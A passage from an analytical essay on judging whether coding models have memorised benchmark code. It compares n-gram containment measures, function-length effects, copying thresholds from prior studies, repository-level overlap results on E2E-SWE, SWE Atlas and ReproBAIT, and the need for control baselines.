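By October 2026, scores on the easier subset were close to the maximum. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries. The premise of the original argument no longer holds for such a model, because it passes nearly everything. Samway and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Zhao and colleagues, and think the scores are so high "likely because frontier models are trained on its public libraries".

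That may be right, but pass rates are weak evidence for or against memorisation. Models have become better programmers since 2024, and Commit0 supplies a skeleton and tests. Samway and colleagues note, when explaining a different result, that the skeleton works as a ready-made plan and the tests leave the agent little to discover. ProgramBench provides neither, and GPT-5.6 Sol working alone with minimal instructions averaged only 0.52 out of 1 on it, although those programs are public too. Exposure in training is clearly not enough to produce a near-perfect score. The two benchmarks are hard to compare, though, because GPT-5.6 models working alone wrote 86% to 92% of their ProgramBench solutions in Python, whatever language the original used, and remembered text is less useful in another language. A more direct test would be to repeat the function-level comparison on the 12 libraries that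 GPT-5.6 Sol completed, this time with control code.

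## How function length changes what a match means

Claude reproduced Commit0's short functions in full more often than its long ones. There are at least four possible reasons:

- A short function contains few n-grams, so its score tends to be either 0% or 100%.
- There are few sensible ways to write it.
- Short pieces of code have more copies in the training data, so a model is more likely to have memorised them.
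- A long function gives the model more chances to depart from the original, whether the model is recalling the code or writing it afresh.

Only the explanation about copies requires the model to have memorised the code, and the model may have seen that code in other projects rather than in the library itself.

### Few windows make scores extreme

At n = 10, a nine-token function body has no windows, a 12-token body has three, and a 200-token body has 191. Changing any one of tokens 3 to 10 in the 12-token body reduces the score to zero, while changing one token in the middle of the 200-token body reduces it only to 95%.

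Suppose a model copies both function bodies, with an independent 5% chance of getting each token wrong. The difference in length affects the spread of the scores but not their average.

| Body | Average containment | Chance of scoring 100% | Chance of scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 60% | 54% | 34% |
| 200 tokens | 60% | 0.004% | close to zero |

A study that counts fully reproduced functions will therefore find more among short functions, even if the model copied every function with the same accuracy. But the number of windows cannot explain a fall in average containment, so if the average also falls with length, at least one of the other explanations must apply.

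### Choices that could have gone differently

Writing a function involves choices, such as whether to use a loop and what to call a variable. If a function involves k independent choices and each agrees with the original with probability p, the whole function matches with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8, the probability of a full match is 0.51 for three choices and about 0.001 for thirty.

A long function can involve many choices (k) and still have few sensible ways to write it, so that the probability of a match at each choice (p) is high. With 30 choices and p = 0.99, the whole function still matches 74% of the time. For example, two programmers could easily write identical code for a long table of constants from a published standard.

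The independence assumption is wrong because one choice in a function affects others. If the original used a dictionary and a model stores its data in a list, many later lines will differ, but if the model also uses a dictionary, that settles many of the later choices. Long functions therefore match by chance more often than the formula implies, though it's hard to know how much more without looking at the code.

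Recall breaks the assumption more severely, because a model reproducing a memorised function takes all its choices from the same source. Suppose a model recalls a function perfectly 10% of the time and otherwise makes each choice independently, with a 0.8 probability of matching. It matches 56% of functions with three choices, but recall accounts for only 18% of those matches. It matches about 10% of functions with thirty choices, and recall accounts for 99% of those matches. Full matches are therefore rarer in longer functions, but each one is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

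The absence of a full match is weaker evidence against memorisation when the function is long. A model that recalls text with 99.5% accuracy per token will reproduce a 12-token body perfectly 94% of the time, but a 200-token body only 37% of the time. For long functions, high partial overlap therefore matters as much as complete reproduction.

### How soon human code becomes distinctive

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, asked how much of a program someone could assemble from pieces of other programs. They split about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, totalling about 420 million lines, into tokens. They counted a token as redundant if it was part of a sequence of a given length that also occurred in another project. To exclude wholesale copying, they skipped import lines and ignored matches between files with the same name or contents.

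They ran the comparison once on the exact text and once with every name consistently replaced by a placeholder. The table gives the range of results for the median project across the three languages.

| Sequence length | Redundant, exact text | Redundant, names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 0–2% | 2–5% |
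| 120 tokens | 0–1% | 1–3% |

Lines in these projects average about seven tokens. Gabel and Su conclude that stretches of about one to seven lines of code are generally not unique.

With exact text, most of the redundancy disappears between 6 and 20 tokens, a range that includes the 10-grams and 12-grams used in the benchmark studies. With names replaced, roughly half or more of the code is still redundant at 20 tokens. Names evidently make short passages much more distinctive, so a study that normalises identifiers needs longer windows or a higher minimum length to get equally strong evidence. Redundancy also depends on whether small edits are allowed. When Gabel and Su kept the original names but let up to four of the 20 tokens differ, redundancy in the median Java project rose from 10% to 64%.

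These figures overstate how often a model would match one particular library by accident, because Gabel and Su searched thousands of projects for each sequence, while a benchmark study searches one reference. They are better evidence that a model could have learned a short sequence almost anywhere. The study doesn't cover Python, and there is far more public code now than in 2010. The growth in code may matter little, since redundancy had mostly levelled off before Gabel and Su had used half of the corpus when they tested the effect of corpus size, but they ran that test on only one Java game.

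### Five-token outputs in bug benchmarks

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, give an example of how little a very short match can mean. They studied program-repair benchmarks, in which a model must fix a real bug. Defects4J, a popular collection of Java bugs, dates from 2014. GitBug-Java came out in 2023 and was designed to avoid bugs that models have already seen. They gave each model part of a corrected file and checked whether it predicted the next five tokens exactly. They did the same with files from 2024 GitHub repositories, after filtering out repositories that overlapped with older code.

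Codegen-multi, a model from 2022, predicted 82% of the five-token sequences in Defects4J. Across all the models, the average on the new repositories was 47% for Java and 48% for Python, which Ramos and colleagues attributed to common coding patterns. Predicting half of the five-token sequences correctly is therefore not a sign of memorisation. The gap between old and new code is better evidence, at 34 percentage points for codegen-multi and 14 for Gemma 2. On GitBug-Java, models scored about the same as on the new repositories, and Llama 3.1 scored about the same on every benchmark.

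A longer test would have separated familiar code from new code more sharply. If codegen-multi's success rates of 82% and 48% applied independently to each successive block of five tokens, the model would get 50 tokens in a row right 14% of the time in Defects4J and 0.06% of the time in new code. The ratio between the two rates would grow from less than 2 to more than 200. The blocks are not independent, so the true ratio would differ, but it should still grow with length.

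The paper's most convincing example is a long one. Given the start of a function from Defects4J, codegen-multi wrote the next 12 lines of the corrected version exactly, including two comments. Another programmer would be unlikely to write one of those comments, which explains that the code assumes three matches.

Short outputs can also fail to match for trivial reasons. Llama 3.1 70B failed to match one five-token sequence only because it put a line break between an opening bracket and the word `self`.

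The same caution applies to bug fixes. Many change only a line or two, and once a model has found the bug, there may be only one natural way to correct it. An exact match with the developer's fix is therefore weak evidence of recall unless the fix includes something arbitrary, like an unusual name.

### Thresholds for ruling out independent creation

In *LiCoEval*, a study of licensing, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to test whether models give credit for code they copy. They first needed a way to identify copying, so they tried to find the point at which coincidence no longer plausibly explains a match.

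They used WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public, and gave it 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 others that it had very probably never seen. All the functions had bodies of more than six lines. The model received the file's opening comments, its import lines, and the function's signature and docstring, and wrote the body. Some of the unseen functions came out with a similarity score as high as 1. Textual similarity was therefore not enough to establish copying, and Xu and colleagues added other conditions. Their standard requires all of the following:

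- The original body has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity is above 3. This is a count of the independent paths through a function, and it rises with each decision point, such as an `if`.
- The two bodies score above 0.6 on at least one of BLEU, Jaccard similarity and edit similarity.
- They share at least one identical comment.

The reasons given for the conditions on length and complexity are much the same as the arithmetic above. A longer function is less likely to match by accident because the model generates it token by token, and each decision point adds to the number of ways the function could have been written.

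Twenty-four of WizardCoder's functions met the standard, all from the training data. Xu and colleagues had chosen the thresholds after looking at these results, so they repeated the test on 20,000 fresh functions with WizardCoder and a second model, Poro. This time 33 outputs met the standard, again all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then examined the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average judged that 32 could not be independent work.

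The standard seems very good at avoiding false alarms. It produced none on WizardCoder's 20,000 unseen functions, which suggests a rate below about 0.015%. But it would be a poor way to measure how much a model has memorised, because it identified only 0.24% of the functions in the first training sample. It excludes functions that WizardCoder recalled without a comment, and those that were too short or too simple.

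One rejected pair shows why complexity should have its own threshold. The original function sends a status report to a web address and is 27 lines long, and WizardCoder's version had a BLEU score of 0.88. But the function's complexity is only 2, and the two versions share no comments. Xu and colleagues call the case ambiguous. Much of the body copies fields from one place to another, which leaves few choices about how to write it despite its length.

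### Copies in the training data

Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022), in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, compared code generated by a small version of T5, an early language model from Google, with everything the model had trained on. They hid blocks of two to six statements in Java methods and had the model fill them in.

With the training set that produced the most copying, 12.5% of outputs with at least two statements were exact copies of training code. This fell to 2.3% for outputs with at least three statements and 0.1% for those with at least five. When copies with different names and types were also counted, the share was about 80% for the shortest group and about 2.5% for the longest. Like Gabel and Su's results, this suggests that the structure of short code is common even when the names are not.

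Ciniselli and colleagues tested the effect of duplication by training four versions of the model, each on data with a different number of near-duplicates removed. Exact copying generally increased with the number of near-duplicates left in, but levelled off between the two least filtered sets. The evidence is suggestive at best, because removing near-duplicates also shrank the data. The least filtered set had three times as many methods as the most filtered one, so the model may have copied more because it had more methods to copy.

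In *What Do Code Models Memorize?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2023; not the ProgramBench team) provide more direct evidence. They generated code from CodeParrot, a Python model with 1.5 billion parameters, and looked for passages of at least six lines that also occurred verbatim in its training data. The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more often the model produced it, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly.

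This supports the explanation based on copies but doesn't rule out the one based on obvious code. Programmers often write obvious code, so it has many copies. A model might also write it without having memorised any of them, so the correlation would be high under either explanation.

### Why longer outputs contain more memorised passages

Another of the team's results seems to contradict the pattern in Commit0, because longer code appeared to contain more memorised material, not less. When Yang, Shi and colleagues raised the maximum length of 20,000 outputs from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the number of distinct memorised passages rose from 26,420 to 61,787.

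The Commit0 analysis measures how much of a function matches, while Yang, Shi and colleagues count matching passages anywhere in the output. Assuming that their outputs reached the maximum length, four times as much text contained only 2.3 times as many matching passages, so the number per thousand tokens fell from 5.2 to 3.0. Some of that fall may be because they counted repeated passages only once.

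The CodeParrot figures also allow a comparison between short and long outputs with the same total amount of text. The model produced 26,420 distinct memorised passages in 20,000 outputs of 256 tokens, and 22,570 in 5,000 outputs of 1,024 tokens. A smaller version showed the same pattern, with 16,966 and 14,031. Each longer output contained more memorised passages because it had more text, not because the model copied at a higher rate. The comparison slightly raises the count for short outputs, because CodeParrot started each output as if at the top of a file, where licence notices and import lines usually go, and 20,000 outputs have four times as many beginnings as 5,000. In a sample of 381 memorised passages, 216 contained licence or copyright text.

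A longer function can have a smaller expected share of matching code and still be more likely to contain a match. Suppose a short function consists of a single stretch of code with a 20% chance of matching the original, and a long one consists of 20 stretches with an independent 5% chance each. The expected matching share falls from 20% to 5%, but the chance that at least one stretch matches rises from 20% to 64%. Memorisation will therefore appear to increase with length if a study reports how many functions contain any memorised code, but to decrease if it reports average containment for the same functions.

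### Telling the explanations apart

One fairly easy test is to cut long functions into 12-token pieces and score each piece as a separate function. If the pieces match in full as often as real 12-token functions do, the number of windows and the extra chances to depart from the source are enough to explain the effect of length. If the pieces match less often, the code in long functions must either be less obvious than the code in short ones or have fewer copies. Pieces from the start of a function make the fairest comparison, because later ones may differ only as a result of an earlier choice.

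To find out how obvious a function is, researchers could have several programmers write it from the same skeleton without seeing the original. If most of them produce the same text, the function's obviousness is enough to explain a model's match. Programmers may remember code from famous libraries, so functions from unfamiliar ones would work better. Researchers can run a similar test on models using newly written functions, provided these are as long and complex as the originals.

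Testing the effect of copies requires a model with public training data. Researchers could take functions of the same length and complexity, count the copies of each, and check whether the model reproduces the frequently copied ones more often. Even then, obviousness and copying are hard to separate by observation, for the reason given above. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes extra copies of selected functions. If the model trained on the extra copies reproduced those functions more often, the copies would be the cause.

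Several of these explanations are probably true at once. I expect that many matches between functions of two or three lines occur because there is one obvious way to write them, but the evidence here is not enough to reliably estimate what share.

### Reporting overlap by length

A study should report overlap by length band, such as 10–19, 20–49, 50–99, and 100 or more tokens. For each band it should give the number of functions, the average containment and the share of functions reproduced in full. No function should fall into more than one band. Ciniselli and colleagues grouped blocks into "at least two" and "at least three" statements, so the 12.5% figure for the "at least two" group includes all the longer blocks, and the rate for blocks of exactly two statements must be higher.

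The length of the reference code is a better basis for length bands than the length of the generated code, because it is the same for every model. Ciniselli and colleagues grouped blocks by generated length and found no significant correlation between exact copying and the length of the reference block. When blocks are grouped by generated length, a model that writes a short standard block where a long one belonged can add to the copies in the shortest group.

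With 10-grams, a minimum function length of 20 tokens would give each function at least 11 windows and would exclude the lengths at which Gabel and Su found the most redundancy. Arguing that a model copied a particular function requires a stricter rule, closer to the one in *LiCoEval*.

The study should state how many functions and tokens its minimum length removes. Gabel and Su noticed that redundancy sometimes rose slightly when they lengthened their sequences, because files too short to contain one sequence dropped out of the calculation. Those files made up at most 1.5% of a project's code, so the effect was negligible, but it might not be in a library full of one-line methods.

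Studies should report overlap averaged over functions alongside overlap weighted by tokens. If a library has 90 functions of 12 tokens, all copied exactly, and 10 functions of 200 tokens, all new, the average overlap per function is 90%. Weighted by tokens, it is 35%. Pooling all the 10-grams lowers it to 12%, because short functions have fewer 10-grams per token. A reader who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model had copied most of the library, when nearly two thirds of the code is new.

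## Overlap in benchmarks that ask for a whole repository

Commit0 supplies a skeleton, so researchers know which original function to compare with each function the model writes. When a benchmark starts from an empty folder, the model chooses the structure, and its functions often have no counterpart in the original. Researchers then have to compare larger units, such as files or whole repositories.

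### Why functions stop pairing up

Yang and colleagues measured how differently models organise the programs in ProgramBench. They looked only at solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, so that each one did most of what the original did. The table gives medians for four models. The originals differ between rows because the models reached 75% on different programs.

| Model | Functions in the original | Functions in the model's version | Average length in the original | Average length in the model's version |
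|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 (29%) | 25 lines | 29 lines (1.16×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 (24%) | 24 lines | 35 lines (1.46×) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 (16%) | 26 lines | 42 lines (1.62×) |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 (10%) | 24 lines | 26 lines (1.08×) |

If one program has 88 functions and the other has 9, pairing them one-to-one leaves out at least 79. The remaining pairs can also be misleading. If a model merges several functions into one, the pairing may miss copied code, as with Commit0's private helpers.

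The models' functions are also not long enough to make up for the missing ones. GPT-5.4 wrote a tenth as many functions as the original, each about 8% longer, which comes to very roughly 11% of the original's function code. Across all nine models, the median solution had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the original. Even if every line of that solution were copied, it would cover only about 38% of the original. Pairing files instead of functions doesn't help much, because the median solution had 3 files and the median original had 15.

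In half of all ProgramBench runs, the model chose a different programming language from the original, so a text comparison would find very little overlap in those runs, even if the model remembered the original code.

One workaround is to compare each piece of the model's code with every piece of the original and keep the best match. *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) did this with classes, which group related functions and data. GPT-5 wrote its own versions of 12 Java repositories from descriptions of their requirements. The study matched each class GPT-5 wrote with the most similar class in the original, then averaged the similarity scores. Several generated classes could match the same original class, which allows for a model that divides the code into classes differently.

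The repositories dated from 2025, after GPT-5's training cutoff in September 2024, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised them. Its average JPlag similarity still rose from 0.08 for the smallest projects to 0.43 for the largest. Larger projects may simply contain more standard framework code, but searching for the best match also favours them. The smallest originals had about 13 classes on average and the largest about 600. If an unrelated class has a 1% chance of looking similar, the chance of finding at least one is 12% among 13 classes and 99.8% among 600. (Incidentally, Donato and colleagues treat high similarity as a merit, because they wanted code close to what the developers wrote.)

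### Pooling the whole repository in E2E-SWE

Ding and colleagues pool the 12-grams from all the files on each side before they calculate containment, which avoids the need for pairing. Moving a copied function to another file, or pasting it into a longer one, therefore barely affects the score. A larger original still has more 12-grams that could match by chance, but a chance match is much less likely for 12 tokens in a row than for the general shape of a class.

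E2E-SWE has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, and the median original has 7,360 lines of code. Ding and colleagues ran each model offline four times on every task to calculate pass@1, but measured containment on one run per model. The table gives the main results.

| Model | Tasks solved (pass@1) | Highest containment on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
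| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.34% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 22.78% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |

The other five models had maxima between 11% and 32%, so eight of the 13 models never exceeded 50%.

Even light editing sharply lowers 12-gram containment, so the counts above 50% miss some edited copies. Based on these counts, Fable 5 probably wrote much of its code from memory on about 16% of the tasks.

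Overlap varies nearly as much within the Claude family as it does between companies. Opus 4.6 never exceeded 34%, while Opus 4.8 passed 50% on 24 tasks, so a check on one model is not a safe guide to its successor.

A different kind of test supports the contrast between Claude and GPT models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) took blocks of code that developers had added to 140 public Python repositories, gave each model the first 40% of a block and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the blocks almost exactly (a similarity of at least 0.9), Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% and Opus 5 reproduced 14.1%. None of the GPT, GLM or Kimi models reproduced more than 1.7%.

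The two studies got different results for some models. Opus 4.8 reproduced only 4.9% of the blocks and Kimi K3 only 0.7%, although both wrote some E2E-SWE repositories that were mostly copies. The studies used different repositories and measures, so it's hard to tell why.

A model that can recite code does not necessarily use it on a task. When the same models worked on Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark normally, their changes had an average similarity of only 0.22 to 0.30 to the developers' changes, and Claude's were not clearly more similar than the other models'. Opus 5.5 had reproduced 27 blocks exactly when asked to continue them, but its own solutions to those tasks contained on average only 20% of the blocks' lines. One possible reason is that the model had to extend an existing project, including code it had written itself, and remembered code may not fit. E2E-SWE may lead to more recall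 because the model starts from an empty folder and has no existing code to match.

### Solve rates on tasks with high overlap

Ding and colleagues compared each model's solve rate on tasks above 50% containment with its rate on the rest. On the high-containment tasks, Fable 5's rate was 0.6 percentage points lower, Opus 5's was 9.6 points higher and Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher. If copying the original were enough to pass, the models should have done much better on the tasks where they copied most. Ding and colleagues conclude that substantial overlap is far from a guarantee of solving the task.

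That conclusion is right, because containment can be high when coverage is low. Suppose the original has 7,000 lines and the model writes 3,000, of which 1,800 are copies. About 60% of the model's code is copied (containment), but it reproduces only about a quarter of the original (coverage). The other 1,200 lines have to do everything the copied lines don't, and a single mistake in them can make the model fail the task.

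The figures are much weaker evidence that memory doesn't help. Each high-overlap group has only 24 to 30 tasks, so if each task counts as one independent pass or fail, the 95% margin of error on each difference is about ±20 percentage points. The results are compatible with no benefit from copying or a large one.

The tasks in the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Suppose that, without recall, a model would solve 45% of the high-overlap tasks and 65% of the others. If recall raised its solve rate on the first group by 20 points, the two rates would be equal and the comparison would show no effect. The comparison could also exaggerate the effect of recall, if models mostly memorise small, easy libraries. The solve rates of models that copied little could provide an independent measure of the same tasks' difficulty.

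Cuadron and Gupta's results were similarly inconclusive. They compared each model's completion rate on repositories from which it could recite code with its rate on the rest. The rate on the first group was 4.6 points lower for Opus 5.5, 7.2 lower for Fable 5, 8.9 higher for Opus 5 and 10.6 higher for Opus 4.8. Every confidence interval for the difference included zero, but they rightly caution that this does not show the groups are equivalent.

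Other results from Ding and colleagues hint that recall can matter when the grading is different. They ran the same 13 models on NL2Repo-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which models write Python repositories from a specification. Each repository is graded with the original project's tests, which may depend on details that the specification leaves out. The models scored low, and Ding and colleagues suspect that many of the tasks are effectively unsolvable because the requirements are vague and the tests are too strict.

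The five models that exceeded 50% containment on at least one E2E-SWE task were also the five best on NL2Repo-Bench. Opus 5 solved 22.1% of the benchmark's tasks, Fable 5 19.2%, Kimi K3 14.4%, and Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 13.5% each. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came third on E2E-SWE, came last with 7.7%. General ability therefore explains the NL2Repo-Bench ranking poorly. A model that remembers the original could supply missing details, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django parameter.

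This is only suggestive, since Ding and colleagues ran each model once on 104 tasks, and fifth and sixth place differ by one task. They also did not measure containment on NL2Repo-Bench. Measuring it would be a good way to test the idea, especially on tasks where the tests require something that isn't in the specification.

### A high score with little overlap

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 61.2% of the 186 E2E-SWE tasks, and its containment never exceeded 14.35% on any task. Most of the tasks can evidently be solved from the specification with code that differs largely from the original, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't mostly test recall.

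GPT-5.6 Sol may still have recalled something useful, such as a library's design, without recalling the text. It may also have learned to avoid reciting code. Opus 5 refused about a third of Cuadron and Gupta's requests to continue source text word for word, so some current models withhold text that they might be able to produce.

A model can produce code with low textual similarity to the original even when it has been given the source. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the full source of six Python projects and asked them to rewrite each one with a new architecture. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% on JPlag, including six below 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, unlike these agents, had no instructions to change the structure, so the experiment shows that such rewrites are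 possible but not that GPT-5.6 Sol produced them.

One model's success without copying does not show how another model succeeded. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar scores, but Fable 5 could have recalled solutions to some tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved by working from the specification. To find out, researchers would need to know how Fable 5 performs on those tasks when it cannot recall the original code.

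### Setting overlap beside the transcript

An agent's transcript of its reasoning and commands can also be evidence of recall, because the agent sometimes mentions details that the task did not supply. *ReproBAIT* used both shared text and transcripts as evidence on the same runs.

Four models each tried to rebuild three AI tools for biology, given either the abstract or the full text of the original paper, for a total of 72 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the transcripts for recalled details. It labelled an attempt "clear" if the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details of the original, "suggestive" if the evidence was inconclusive, and otherwise "none". The overlap figures below come from the 25-token measure in *ReproBAIT*.

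Most of the evidence came from ProteinMPNN, a protein-design tool that has been public since 2022. Each row of the table covers three attempts.

| Model | Material supplied | Clear | Suggestive | None | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | abstract | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | full paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | abstract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | full paper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
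| GPT-5.6 Sol | abstract | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | full paper | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | abstract | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | full paper | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.2% |

The two methods agree best at the extremes. The three rows with the highest overlap all contain clear labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol with only the abstract shows no sign of recall on either measure. The two methods also broadly agree on RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool published in September 2025, where no attempt received a clear label and average overlap never exceeded 0.3%.

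For both Kimi K3 with the abstract and Qwen, the judge found signs of recall, but the search for 25-token matches found hardly any matching text. An agent can remember an unusual setting and use it in code it writes itself, which would appear in the transcript but not in the search.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the judge. It gave three "suggestive" labels to attempts at the third tool, which has no public code to recall. It also flagged 14 of the 36 attempts with the full paper and 10 of the 36 with the abstract, although agents with the full paper have less need to rely on memory. *ReproBAIT* suggests that agents were drawing on the supplied paper, so the judge may have mistaken some details taken from it for recall. The "clear" labels, which occur only for ProteinMPNN, seem more reliable than the "suggestive" ones.

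An average overlap of 6.3% over three attempts could mean that each attempt copied a little, or that one scored 19% and the other two 0%. The denominator also includes all the code the agent wrote, so if the agent recalled the core of the tool exactly but added long scripts for training and testing, the percentage would be small even though the most important part was a copy. Overlap for each file would be more informative than a single figure for the whole workspace.

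*ReproBAIT* describes its results as moderate evidence of memorisation for ProteinMPNN and little evidence for the other two tools. This assessment seems about right. Neither method can show how much recall improved the finished tools.

### The screen for copied patches in *SWE Atlas*

*SWE Atlas* gives models an existing repository to change, so its screen compares patches instead of complete programs. A patch is a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. The screen measures the Jaccard similarity of the added lines. It also uses Python's standard comparison tool to measure sequence similarity, which accounts for order and covers the full text of the patch. The table shows the averages for refactoring and for a second kind of task, writing tests.

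| Task | Model | Jaccard similarity of added lines | Sequence similarity of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.14–0.16 |

The ranges for test writing cover two different agent programs.

*SWE Atlas* sets no numerical threshold for memorisation. It argues that a model reciting the original patches would produce a cluster of similarities near 1.0, and that the results don't fit this. But an average can hide such a cluster. If a fifth of the refactoring patches were exact copies and the rest had a Jaccard similarity of 0.39, the average would still be 0.51. A histogram, or a count of patches above 0.9, would show whether the cluster exists.

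The refactoring scores also include matches that don't come from memorisation. Moving a function to another file adds all its lines to that file, and anyone who makes the same move adds the same lines. Sequence similarity counts even more of these matches, because a patch also includes the lines it removes and usually some unchanged lines around them, all of which come from the repository the model received.

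Writing tests leaves much more freedom than refactoring, and the models' tests shared only about a tenth of their added lines with the originals. These lower scores are therefore better evidence against widespread copying than the refactoring scores, although both are averages.

The agents in *SWE Atlas* had internet access, so a match could also have come from looking up the answer. A search of their tool calls found attempts to fetch files from GitHub in 4 of 210 trials, and all four trials failed the task. Looking up answers is therefore unlikely to explain the similarity of the patches that passed.

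### What could inflate the figures

None of these three studies measured overlap on control repositories, so it is unclear how much overlap to expect from a model that was not trained on the original.

Some overlap is probably to be expected. Moumoula and colleagues compared rewrites of different projects with each other and found a median JPlag similarity of 3.0%, with a maximum of 10.5%. Programs that do the same job should share more code than unrelated ones do. These percentages aren't directly comparable to 12-gram containment, but they are a reason not to draw strong conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol's maximum of 14.35%.

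Several kinds of code could match without any recall of the particular project:

- Licence notices often appear at the top of every file. A 100-token notice contains 89 12-grams. If a model puts it in 20 files of 1,000 tokens each, it adds about 9 percentage points to containment. Capping repeats doesn't prevent this if the original has the notice in at least 20 files too.
- Generated files come from a tool instead of a programmer. For example, a parser generator turns a description of a language into source code, much of it fixed text. If the developers and the model both used the same generator, long passages could match.
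- Some tables have only one correct version. The encryption standard AES uses a fixed table of 256 values, which gives about 500 matching 12-grams if both programs write the values in the same format.
- Boilerplate, such as command-line setup and the declarations that a framework requires, varies little between projects. The specification may also prescribe the names of public functions and their arguments.

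E2E-SWE's largest category, parsers and programming languages, has 28 tasks, and another six tasks cover security and cryptography, so these possibilities are realistic. Ding and colleagues do not say whether they excluded licence notices, generated files or boilerplate, or whether their tokeniser discards comments.

However, these sources of overlap are unlikely to explain the main result, because all 13 models received the same tasks. On the 30 tasks where Fable 5's overlap exceeded 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol's was at most 14.35% and Muse Spark 1.3's at most 11.09%, so the tasks evidently don't force much overlap. These sources could explain the gap only if Claude models added far more licence text or generated code than the others did, which is possible for a few tasks but hard to believe for 30.

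The highest containment for each model is much less reliable, because it comes from one task in one run. A small repository full of standard tables could produce a figure above 90%. Opus 4.8 has the highest maximum in the study, 98.49%, but Fable 5 passed both thresholds on more tasks. A low maximum is more informative, because no task in that run scored higher. The median and the 90th percentile would describe a typical task better than the maximum does.

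The counts are also uncertain because each model was run only once. In Moumoula and colleagues' experiment, three runs of the same Claude model with the same instructions on one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Recall from training may vary less than deliberate rewriting, but a single run can't show whether it does. If tasks vary independently, a repeat would typically change a count of 30 by about five or fewer. Chance could therefore explain the gap between Fable 5's 30 tasks and Opus 4.8's 24, but not the gap between either count and GPT-5.6 Sol's zero.

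## Comparing overlap with code the model is less likely to have memorised

As with Commit0, an overlap score is hard to interpret without control code. Agents wrote 204 passing fixes for *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, and 53 of them (about a quarter) were equivalent to the developers' fix, contained it or formed part of it. Many bugs have only one sensible repair, so some of these fixes could match without having been memorised.

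A statistical test from Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, shows how much depends on the baseline, the rate at which matches arise without memorisation. To find out whether a model trained on a repository, they give it the beginnings of many snippets and count how often it completes a chosen word exactly. Let P₀ be the chance of a hit on a repository outside the training data. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least k hits in n tries without any training on the repository is

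p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀ⁱ × (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where the sum runs from i = k to n and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of n. Suppose a model scores 7 hits in 20 tries. If P₀ is 0.1, p is about 0.002, which is strong evidence of training. If P₀ is 0.25, p is 0.21, and the same seven hits are unremarkable.

Wu and colleagues keep P₀ low by choosing snippets that recur within the repository, contain a word that is rare elsewhere, and are hard to predict from the code before them. A study of n-gram overlap usually can't be so selective, because the benchmark determines which code the model writes. It has to measure the baseline on control code instead, and researchers have used three kinds:

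- Similar tasks from other sources, such as bug fixes from other popular projects. The model may have memorised these too, and they may be harder or easier than the benchmark.
- Code written after the training cutoff. The model can't have trained on it, although new code sometimes copies old code, and newer tasks may differ in other ways.
- The older, buggy version of the same function. It has nearly the same length, style and purpose as the corrected version, but the model may have memorised both.

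(A similar model that never trained on the code would be a cleaner comparison, but outsiders can't obtain one for a commercial model.)

### Rebuilding functions removed from SWE-bench

Liang and colleagues tried all three, though their version of the post-cutoff control was imperfect. For each SWE-bench bug, they deleted the functions that developers had changed to fix it. They gave the model the repository's name, the bug report, the rest of the file, and the name and location of each missing function. The model had to write the complete functions in one reply, without seeing other files or running any code. They scored the output by its 5-gram containment, measured against the developers' corrected version.

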